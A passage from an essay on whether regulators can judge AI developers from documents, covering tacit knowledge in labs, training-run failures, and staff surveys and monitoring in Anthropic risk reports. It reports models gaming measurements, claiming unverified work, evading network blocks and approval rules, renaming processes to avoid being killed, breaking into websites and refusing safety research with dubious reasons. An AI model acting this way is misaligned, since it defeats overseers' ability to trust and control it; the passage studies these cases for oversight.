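In biology the omissions could be just as small, but the researchers found them and wrote them down. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) describes a collaboration on breast cells between laboratories in Berkeley and Boston. Both laboratories broke down breast tissue into separate cells, labelled the cells with fluorescent markers and used a machine to sort them by type. They believed they were following the same method, but their results did not match. They found the reason only when researchers from the two laboratories worked side by side on the same tissue. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously while enzymes broke it down, the other rocked it gently for much longer, and neither had thought this step worth mentioning.

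Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips (2017), in *A Long Journey to Reproducible Results*, described a similar effort by three American laboratories to test whether chemical compounds lengthen the lives of nematode worms. The worms live only about 20 days, and some batches lived a full day longer when the technician handled them more gently. The laboratories spent an hour of one teleconference debating how to pick up a worm. After they agreed on a technique, they still found a three-day difference in lifespan, and then discovered that one laboratory counted a worm's age from when the egg hatched and the others from when it was laid. They adopted shared stocks and detailed protocols, and wrote an app that prompted staff to record the full details of each plate of worms. After more than a year of pilot experiments, they had almost eliminated the systematic differences between laboratories, although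 repeated runs within one laboratory still varied.

Most of this was what Collins calls relational knowledge. The missing details went into better protocols, which the next laboratory could start from. The breast-cell researchers had to meet to discover what was missing, but the worm laboratories did much of their work by email and teleconference. These laboratories could also compare their results with a second set and see where they disagreed, which a lone reader of a document cannot do. People who try to reproduce machine-learning papers make the same kind of comparison.

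### A bomb design from the library

The strongest evidence that documents can be enough comes from a secret experiment at Livermore. In 1964 the laboratory began testing whether a country with no access to classified information could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the task to two physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. They produced a complete design. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at three person-years over about two and a half years. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, one of the physicists later recalled being told that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

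This was a stricter test of documents than any of the cases above. The laboratory let the physicists communicate with their support staff only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. In the report edited by Frank, the physicists complained that they lost a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the answers. Early on, they also put off some questions and never asked others because they didn't want to look foolish. These problems slowed the physicists but didn't stop them.

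The physicists had some advantages that an outsider might lack. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of open literature on explosives and reactors. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank said no and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge results like this one, and note that students, and scientists awaiting security clearance, had also drafted roughly feasible designs from public sources. They answer that the basic idea of the bomb was already in place when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and that most of the work lay in turning it into an object. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. In *Tacit Knowledge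 as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that a country also needs, among other things, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The Livermore physicists did not have to supply any of this, and nobody built the bomb they designed.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme offers some evidence that written information was not enough. From the mid-1970s Iraq collected the open literature, bought advanced equipment and obtained relevant computer programs, but by 1991 it still had no weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people and the Israeli air raid that disabled an Iraqi reactor in 1981. They also concede that nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon.

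The two sides are mostly talking about different abilities. The Livermore experiment shows that a few very good people can understand a complicated device from documents well enough to design one, but not that they could have built it. A regulator doesn't need to build anything, so the experiment is more encouraging for regulators than the other side's evidence. But the physicists didn't know whether their design would have worked until experienced weapons designers told them.

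### Copying a result and judging one

Everybody in these cases was trying to make or repeat something, whereas a regulator has to decide whether to believe a company's account of its model. The regulator's task is easier in one way. A builder who gets one detail wrong may end up without a working laser, but a regulator who doesn't know hundreds of details of a training run can still notice that a safety test was too weak to support the company's conclusion. So these cases don't show that regulators must be able to train a model.

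Judging an AI model is harder in another way. The laser builders could see whether their laser worked, and the Glasgow group had a Russian figure to aim at. When scientists have no such check, they face what Collins calls the "experimenters' regress". They can tell whether an experiment was done well only by whether it gave the right result, but they disagree about what the right result is. Regulators can face the same problem when judging a claim that a model has no dangerous abilities, and neither a longer report nor a visit to the company would remove it.

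The weapons laboratories had to judge components as well as make them. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a warhead component, it sent a report to the designers, who decided whether the defect mattered. In the late 1980s the designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. The factory could send a description and get back a decision, so it did not need to learn to judge defects as the designers did. This worked because the factory trusted the designers and both wanted a working weapon. A regulator can't assume that it can trust a company or that the two want the same thing.

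Even the judgment of trusted experts needs checking against results. In 1958 the United States began a three-year voluntary pause in nuclear testing, during which some designers grew more confident in their computer models. After the pause, an underground test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Daily laboratory work had not protected them from this mistake, and it would not protect an inspector they trained.

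Reporting difficulty, as Collins proposed, helps people judge a result as well as reproduce it. Mistakes in the sapphire experiment nearly always made the Q too low, so a low reading meant little unless one knew how hard the experimenters had tried. Tests of a model's abilities often err in the same direction, because a half-hearted attempt to get a dangerous answer makes the model look safer than it is. A regulator should therefore ask how many approaches the testers tried, how long they spent and whether the results were still improving when they stopped, all of which a company can put in writing.

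The laser builders answered only what visitors asked, and regulators face the same problem. People who have done similar work know which details to ask about, such as where the capacitor goes in a laser or something comparable in a safety test. This gives regulators a reason to hire them, whether they work on site or send questions by email.

The lesson about trust is the hardest to apply. The Glasgow physicists were convinced of the Russian result after a few days in Moscow, before they had seen a single high reading, because their hosts were careful and seemed honest. The result turned out to be right, but a week in the laboratory of careful, honest people who were wrong would probably have been just as convincing.

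## Know-how from training runs and failed experiments

Staff at AI companies learn part of their craft through practice, as laboratory scientists do. A large training run occupies hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks and costs too much to repeat casually, so when something goes wrong, staff often have to act before they understand the problem. What they learn this way is a good test of premise 1, that developers know safety-relevant things that are in no document. Most companies keep this knowledge private, but a few projects have published their logs and their mistakes.

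### What goes wrong in a large run

Hardware often fails during large training runs. The processors work in step, so one failure usually stops the whole job, and staff restart it from the last checkpoint. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 processors. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. Meta also released its engineers' 114-page logbook. *OPT-175B*, an online note about the run, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Later teams planned for such failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run for an open model with 65 billion weights, in which hardware failed almost every week and the team kept four spare machines ready to swap in.

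Some faults in a training run produce no error message. *GeoGalactica* (2024), a report on a model for the earth sciences, describes a few faulty machines that returned wrong results this way, causing failures that the team could not reproduce. Software faults can be just as hard to notice. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a second-hand and partly rumoured account of trouble at closed companies, attributes early problems in training OpenAI's GPT-4 to rounding errors when processors added up their results. In a common 16-bit number format, a program that keeps adding 1 gets stuck at 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050 and each new sum rounds back down. Many small corrections to a model's weights can be lost in the same way.

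The loss can also diverge, meaning it shoots up and doesn't come back down. Meta's team found that the run would recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the program adjusts the weights at each step. They also learned to choose the checkpoint using two other readings that tended to go wrong when the loss did. They picked restart points where the first was still healthy and after which the second would fall. Engineers learn this by watching a run, but Zhang and colleagues described it in one sentence, including the threshold for the first reading.

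Bad data and faulty reward environments are harder to notice because training carries on normally. The environments that rewarded Anthropic's model for guessing credentials are one example. Another comes from Marin, an open project that published a retrospective on training a model with 32 billion weights. Late in the run, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The staff found that some of the test questions had got into the training data through an old cached file. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these were in a different format from the test, and the model did worse on the format it hadn't seen. The staff investigated because the score was so low, and they might not have done so if the leak had raised it.

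### How staff decide what to do

Before that, Marin's run had a more serious problem with repeated loss spikes. Of the outside practitioners who saw the plots, some told the staff that the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. In notes from the time, included in a report on attempts to fix the spikes, the staff saw reason for optimism because the model was well ahead of their earlier, smaller one for the same amount of computing.

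The staff limited how far a single step could change the model, then added a second limit, which they accidentally switched off for a few thousand steps. They also had the program skip suspicious steps. The spikes continued, and at step 80,000 they became unavoidable. The staff tried rebuilding part of the training program's memory of past steps and then tried a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but neither worked for long. They then changed the model's architecture halfway through training by adding QK-Norm, which keeps some of its internal numbers from growing too large. The spikes vanished, and *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that the model was back on its expected path within about 10 billion tokens, in a run of more than 6 trillion.

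The remedy, QK-Norm, was already in the literature. Google DeepMind and the developers of OLMo, another fully open family of models, had both reported that it helps to prevent spikes. Marin's staff had considered using it from the start but decided against it because two of their earlier runs had been stable without it. They later put that decision down to "some hubris". They could not tell from what they had read whether this run would need it.

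The conflicting advice is also a reason for caution about any skill experienced engineers may have at reading loss curves. Knowledgeable people looked at the same plots, and they could not all have been right.

Developers sometimes get a training run to succeed without knowing why. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, most of them in specialised sub-networks known as experts, only a few of which process any given token. In the first attempts, the work was spread more and more unevenly among the experts until some collapsed and the loss stopped improving. The developers tried several fixes, each of which helped for a while. Short of time, they made six changes at once, and the next run went smoothly. They ran no controlled tests, so they can't say which of the six mattered. One of the changes had no effect at first because a bug had set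 its strength to zero. When the developers turned it on mid-run, they had to make it a hundred times weaker than planned.

*Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's own account, explains why the company didn't investigate further. The whole effort, including three smaller models, cost $20 million, and the company writes that "we don't have infinite retries." An inspector who sat with the engineers throughout could have learned their recipe but not why it worked, because the engineers couldn't explain it themselves.

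Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company found a bug while training SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. For two days the loss fell and the logs looked normal. But when the staff compared the model with saved checkpoints of an older one about half the size, at the same stage of training, the new model was worse. They had already tested nearly every difference between the two runs except the software that split the new model across two processors. They trained a small model with and without the split, and found that the software used the same random seed for both parts, so their starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The staff fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the training, which had already used a trillion tokens.

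The team had used past experience to find an earlier bug. The loss curve looked noisier than usual, which reminded them of a fault from a few years before, when a program had shuffled documents but not the passages within them. They checked the new program and found a similar fault. A newcomer would not have had that experience to draw on, but anyone who has read the playbook now knows that a noisy curve can be a sign of this kind of fault.

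### What a reader of these records still lacks

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, notes that developers have rarely released complete training logbooks, and cites Meta's as an example. Tunstall, who helped produce the playbook, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper.

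These lessons can evidently be recorded elsewhere, though. The playbook is long and detailed. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a session of about an hour and a half for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model, presents lessons from the laboratory's own runs as a series of dos and don'ts. The session wouldn't make anyone an expert, but much of what the laboratory learned through hard experience can apparently be put on slides.

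Readers still have trouble judging how far to trust each lesson. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with one-line conclusions, one of which is that a particular tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) "is the best". Readers can't tell from that line how close the runner-up came or whether the result would hold for a model ten times the size. Marin links to the underlying data, so a patient reader could look into the first question. Readers may also look for technical reasons behind choices that had none. According to the retrospective on Marin's smaller model, the staff had not planned its training phases, and chose them as deadlines moved and new data became available.

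Hugging Face thinks practice matters most. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains every year. Its examples are the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. This is plausible, but both are well funded and can afford to train often, so it's hard to tell how much of their success comes from practice.

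The main limitation of these projects is that they are small and mostly describe pretraining. The person quoted second-hand in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* expects new kinds of failure at every new scale. If that is right, the public record is a poor guide to what a frontier company's engineers have learned in the past year. The record also contains little about how companies train a model to behave well.

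The results for premise 1 are mixed. Developers clearly learn much that doesn't appear in a typical published report. But most of what the open projects disclosed was already recorded in logs, plots and staff discussions, and closed companies presumably keep similar records. AI agents that do this work also leave transcripts. Much of the knowledge is therefore missing only from the documents that outsiders see.

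### When the reader can ask questions

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) gives some idea of how much it helps to be able to ask a paper's authors questions. Over six years, Raff tried to reimplement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he reproduced 162 papers (63.5%). He wrote to the authors about 50 of the papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't.

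That contrast is too stark to be entirely due to the replies. By subtraction, Raff reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he never contacted, about 68%, so he usually didn't need a reply. He presumably wrote mainly when he was stuck, so the 50 papers were probably harder than average. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Even so, the answers probably helped him reproduce 22 of these harder papers.

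The missing pieces were often small, such as an omitted step, an ambiguous symbol or an unreported setting. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. He reproduced every paper that he could implement after a single reading, so clear writing evidently helped a lot. But he never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one, and he wondered whether such papers left out too much about how their authors had organised the machines. Raff made all the attempts himself, so the figures partly reflect his background and persistence.

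AI agents can now write this sort of code quickly and try dozens of values for a missing setting, where Raff might have tried a few. That should make small experiments much easier to reproduce. It helps less with a frontier training run, where one wrong guess could cost millions of dollars and it is still far cheaper to ask someone who was present.

### Knowing what did not work

Much of what a developer learns is negative know-how, meaning knowledge of which attempts failed. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that the experiments leading up to a model can take about ten times as much computing as training the model itself. A competitor who knew which of those experiments to skip could avoid much of that computing.

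US trade-secret law covers knowledge of failed experiments. Information can qualify if it has economic value because competitors don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, this includes the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The protection is hard to enforce because an engineer who joins a rival will remember that a method failed even if she takes no files, and her old employer would struggle to prove that she had steered her new colleagues away from it.

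Negative results are also easy to misread unless the reader knows how hard people tried, as with the sapphire measurements. Marin's staff tried an optimizer called Muon to rescue their troubled run, and abandoned it when the loss began to climb. But Arcee used Muon to train all three of its Trinity models, so a list of failures that included only the words "Muon didn't work" would be misleading. Marin's retrospective adds that the staff probably needed more time to tune it.

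For a regulator, the important failures are those of safety methods. Suppose a company tries 40 ways of stopping a model from lying, none of which really works, and each has a 5% chance of passing the company's test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A report that describes only the method that passed would look the same as a report on a method that worked the first time. The company could correct this by stating that it tried 40 methods and briefly describing the other 39. It might reasonably refuse to publish that list, but it could still give it to a regulator in confidence.

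### How much of this matters for safety

A regulator has no obvious use for most of the knowledge in these records, such as how Arcee kept its model's experts in use. But a few of the failures could matter a great deal, such as the SmolLM3 bug that made a model perform like one about half its size. If a frontier company fixed a similar bug, its next model could be a larger improvement than outsiders would expect from past releases.

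Buck Shlegeris estimates that inside information is worth about 2.5 months of waiting. He counts only information that helps make AI go well, so a secret that is very valuable to a competitor might add nothing to his estimate.

He ranks knowledge of safety work first, especially alignment training. The public knows very little about how companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities. These details could affect how likely a model is to scheme. One commenter replied that character training is already fairly open because both OpenAI and Anthropic have written about it, but published aims don't show what happened in training.

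Buck also includes in this category how a company's people react to evidence of misalignment and whether they would decide well under pressure. He says this is hard to assess from outside, though not secret. It fits premise 2 better than anything else on his list. No regulator would put much weight on executives' written assurances that their own judgment is good, but spending months in the same building as them might provide some evidence about it.

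Second, insiders know what new models can do before the public does. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept quiet about o1, its first reasoning model, for about ten months. Buck thought competition had since shortened these leads. Insiders have also misjudged what they had built. ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it.

Buck puts algorithms and architecture last. He thinks none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, is important for understanding alignment. He makes a few exceptions for other technical discoveries. One is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google DeepMind published them. Another is the negative finding that simply scaling up reinforcement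 learning on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains in capability. He believes OpenAI's staff learned this well before outsiders, and it would have been useful to anyone trying to forecast AI progress.

His figure is low partly because employees learn mainly about their own company, and some information stays within particular teams. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. A commenter added that insiders who are sure of their own approach may disregard good research elsewhere. An official with access to several companies would avoid some of these limits and could notice, for instance, that two companies had independently given up on the same safety method.

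Buck warns that the amount of information a month represents can change. If AI speeds up AI research, two months could contain as much progress as a year does now, and someone that far behind might be working on problems that no longer matter. A 2.5-month lag would then be a much bigger handicap than it is today.

One of Buck's main reasons for thinking that companies hide little is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones, even though open developers have less computing power and worse data. If the leading companies had large technical secrets, the gap should be wider. But open developers can narrow it by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Arcee, for example, used instructions written by stronger "teacher" models in its post-training. Distillation lets a developer copy what a model does without learning how its makers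 achieved it. Buck concedes in a footnote that the capability gap therefore understates how far behind the open developers' algorithms are.

The law may do little to stop this. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats it as an open question whether a customer who violates the terms of service by extracting outputs on a massive scale has misappropriated a trade secret.

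Commenters on Buck's post had other doubts about the comparison. One thought companies had kept many trade secrets from the public, and found that hard to reconcile with open models being so close. Perhaps distillation helped more than Buck thought, the open models were worse than they seemed, or the secrets didn't matter much. Another argued that open developers concentrate on coding and agentic tasks and are further behind in other areas, and that more test questions leak into their training data. The closeness of open models is decent evidence that no company has a large and lasting technical lead. It is weak evidence about alignment training, because models with very different training histories can get similar scores.

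In the reply most relevant to premise 4, a commenter argued that running one's own experiments is better than reading a company's results. He drew on reinforcement learning's distinction between a system that learns from its own attempts and one that learns from records of another's attempts. He offered no evidence, but Hugging Face's search for its bug is a fair illustration. The logs looked normal, and an outsider could have read them closely without finding the fault. The staff found it by training a small model twice, changing one thing between runs.

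But the commenter added that one could also learn by questioning people who had run experiments, which is roughly what Raff did by email. A regulator with the power to demand answers could also ask a company to run a particular comparison. The regulator would need someone who could think of the right comparison, but it would not need its own staff to run it.

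## Staff impressions of a model as evidence

A regulator who questions a company's staff will hear impressions as well as facts. Staff may say that a model has poor taste, gives up too easily or is nowhere near ready to do their jobs. Developers now base some important safety conclusions on impressions like these. If the impressions don't correspond to anything real about the model, premise 1 covers less than it seems to, because staff would have only opinions where they appear to have knowledge.

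### Sixteen answers

In its Risk Report for February 2026, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate AI research. A model that could do so might speed up AI progress so much that no one could manage it. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

The company's tests no longer strongly supported that rating. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on most of the research tasks in one internal set. On a second set it scored 0.613, just above the designer's threshold of 0.6. Above that threshold, the test could not rule out that a model had the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a steady pace. The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff.

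The survey asked whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought so. Staff said the model had plenty of "raw power" but could not manage a vague, week-long task, lacked knowledge of the company's priorities and was bad at revising its plans. Anthropic had deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles, so the respondents were not all enthusiasts. Some of them had also used earlier checkpoints.

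METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the report in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and a summary of what happened afterwards. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the answer that Anthropic reported. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no because the person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

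METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so its follow-up could reduce the number of alarming answers but not increase it. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question and given answers that implied less risk than they intended.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input on whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue, but anyone who read the heading could tell what answer the company expected.

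METR objected more strongly to the choice of answers. The lowest available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people would tick that box whether they privately put the chance at 1% or 49%, so 16 such answers fit any average from zero to almost 50%, as would 1,600. If the person who never answered was certain that the model would qualify, the average could be as high as 53%, since (15 × 50 + 100) / 16 ≈ 53. A 1% chance might count as "very low", but a 49% chance within three months certainly would not. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

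The size of the sample matters less. Suppose Anthropic had drawn the 15 people who answered at random from a large staff. If a share q of the staff thought the model would qualify, the chance that the sample included none of them would be (1 − q)^15, which falls below 5% once q is above about 18%. The survey would then be fair evidence that few staff held this view, but no evidence of whether the majority was right.

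The question also covered only part of the risk. METR pointed out that a model could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Such a model would not have replaced every researcher, but it could still make AI progress much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. Anthropic had privately shared some examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

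The evidence that persuaded METR came largely from outside the company, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on insiders. But some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model, and a model that a company never releases will have no history of public use to examine. Staff impressions therefore matter most when there is little other evidence to check them against.

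### Later reports

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview for a system card published in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had before, but didn't do so this time. It described the results as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher.

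The AI commentator Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic should have asked whether the survey results ruled out the model being a replacement, and thought they didn't. That goes a little too far. If the model had been as good as a junior colleague, more than a handful of the 18 staff surveyed would probably have noticed, so the survey is some evidence that it wasn't. How strong that evidence is depends on how quickly people would notice, which nobody has measured.

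Another reason for doubt is that the surveys gave nearly the same result for two models of very different ability. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people (31%) had declined to call the threshold unlikely for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the one and the four together make five of 18 (28%), yet Anthropic considered that model a bigger step forward than its usual trend. The samples are tiny and may have included different people. Staff may also expect more of a "junior researcher" as the models take over the easier parts of the job.

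By then the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic wrote that it reached its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly because staff had been using the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called it an informed decision, but added that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

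Here a developer asserts premise 2 about one of its own safety decisions. The company's explanation is reasonable. The model did very well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as tests, so whatever still separated it from a researcher lay in work that nobody had managed to define. But a company could give the same explanation for a model that had crossed the threshold without anyone realising, and a regulator reading the card could not tell which had happened.

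Anthropic tried to convey the intuition with examples. In one, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier as a new best. A reader outside Anthropic can see why a research group would hesitate to hire someone who did that. Examples can therefore convey part of the judgment, but Anthropic had gone looking for failures, so its examples don't show how common failures are.

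The June card for Claude Mythos 5 partly fixed this. Anthropic drew its examples from a sample of 886 everyday uses and counted each kind of problem. In 41 uses (4.6%) the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block when it should have stopped. In one of those nine, a company rule required two approvals for code written by an AI agent. The model planned to put a person's name on the work so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

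Daily use was still the "most significant factor" in the verdict, but a reader could now compare these figures with those for the next model. The card gave no figures for human engineers, who also say they have tested things when they haven't. Without knowing how often they do this, a reader can't easily judge how far the model falls below a junior engineer.

Anthropic's August Risk Report added CoBench, a test that gives a model problems the company's staff had already solved and scores how often it finds the cause (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mythos Preview found the cause of 54.8% of the problems, Mythos 5 of 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 of 62.8%. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, so the scores understate what the models can do across all such problems. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score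 about 85%. That figure is itself a judgment, but outsiders can at least see how close each new model comes to it.

Staff impressions had also begun to change. Zvi reports that a substantial number of engineers were now saying that a model might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had much less evidence in other fields. Its estimate that AI was speeding up robotics research by 10% came from one interview. Before it let staff use Model 2 widely, the company held a short review that consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible and relied mainly on evidence from earlier checkpoints.

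### What people notice in ordinary use

Anthropic also counts its staff's everyday use of Claude as a safeguard. According to the February report, employees flag surprising or worrying behaviour through a thumbs-down button or in internal chat channels, especially in their first few days with a new model. The company usually waits days or weeks before making a new model the default. After release, Anthropic also gets feedback from customers, social media and outside researchers.

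The best argument for this kind of monitoring is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. Someone has to think of a way the model might fail before writing a test for it, but people who use a model for thousands of unrelated jobs will run into failures that nobody thought of, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

Feedback on Mythos 5 is a more recent example. Early users inside and outside the company complained of laziness and "context anxiety", meaning that the model stopped complicated tasks early for no clear reason. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found cases in which it stopped early and its internal activity represented the reason as fatigue or a shortage of tokens, neither of which it mentioned to the user. Whether or not the complaints prompted that research, they described something the researchers could find by other means.

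Ordinary use is much worse at finding rare behaviour. Anthropic wrote that none of the casual feedback on Mythos 5 was entirely new compared with earlier models, and that some of it conflicted with more careful measurements. Its automated monitoring found stranger behaviour, including a case in which the model disguised the destination of its web traffic to get past a network block. In another case, agents accidentally put in the same workspace killed one another's processes and gave their own processes misleading names to keep them from being killed.

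Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At that rate, someone who carefully read 1,000 responses would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one, since 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095. Anyone who did see one would probably think it was a fluke. A large staff would see more, but somebody would have to combine their reports.

People who work every day with a model that nearly always behaves well also come to trust it, so they check it less carefully and get worse at noticing when it misbehaves. Claude asks the user for approval before it runs certain commands. Anthropic found that these checks were weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands people review are harmless. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes automatically.

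Even when staff notice something odd, the company may not investigate it. Anthropic is more likely to assign a team to a frequent problem than to a rare one with no clear path to catastrophe. The company had also not tested how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model.

Outside testers have sometimes found behavior that a developer's staff missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes gave dubious reasons for refusing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic had not identified this, although its staff used Claude for safety research. It replied that the refusals were rare in ordinary use and easy to get around. That is probably why its staff had not noticed them.

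Two failures disclosed in August were larger, though they concerned Anthropic's systems more than staff impressions of a model. Zvi highlights 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model had open internet access it wasn't supposed to have. In three incidents it broke into real websites. Nobody noticed until similar events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's filters against help with biological weapons. Capable people with full access to both systems took a long time to learn that something was wrong.

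### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out a general test of when skilled intuition works in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for showing how badly confident people can judge, and Klein for studying firefighters and others who made good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition, much as Polanyi did. It works only if the environment is regular enough for cues to keep the same meaning, and if the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what they mean.

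Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. They couldn't at first explain how, but when researchers took them through particular cases, they identified cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't meet the conditions, so their intuitions are poor. They can feel just as sure as the nurses, so confidence is not a good guide to whether an intuition is reliable. A person's intuitions can also be reliable about one part of a job and unreliable about another.

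Model developers partly meet the condition of regularity. A company's successive models are trained in similar ways and tend to have similar faults. Anthropic relied on this in February, when it wrote that its earlier models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing and public use. Someone who has worked with several Claude models can probably guess what kinds of mistakes the next one will make. But those guesses are based on weaker models, and a risk assessment is largely about what a stronger model might do differently.

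Staff get feedback on some judgments much sooner and more often than on others. An engineer who thinks a model's code contains a bug can run the code and find out within minutes, and she does this many times a day. Someone who thinks a training run is about to fail usually finds out within hours or days, but few people see enough troubled runs to get much practice.

Hardly anyone finds out whether a model could replace a junior researcher within three months, because somebody would first have to build better scaffolding and try it, and by then the company would probably have moved on to another model. METR was particularly sceptical that staff could judge the upper limit of what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. The only decisive feedback on whether a model would do something disastrous if it had the chance is the disaster itself. Behaviour in tests is a weak substitute,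 partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand and didn't wash between patients, so he was giving them the disease. A milder version of this could happen at an AI company if an engineer believes that a model can't handle a week-long project. She won't give it one, so she will never see it succeed, and her belief will seem better supported every month.

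### Feeling faster

METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own experiment in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and had them list 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

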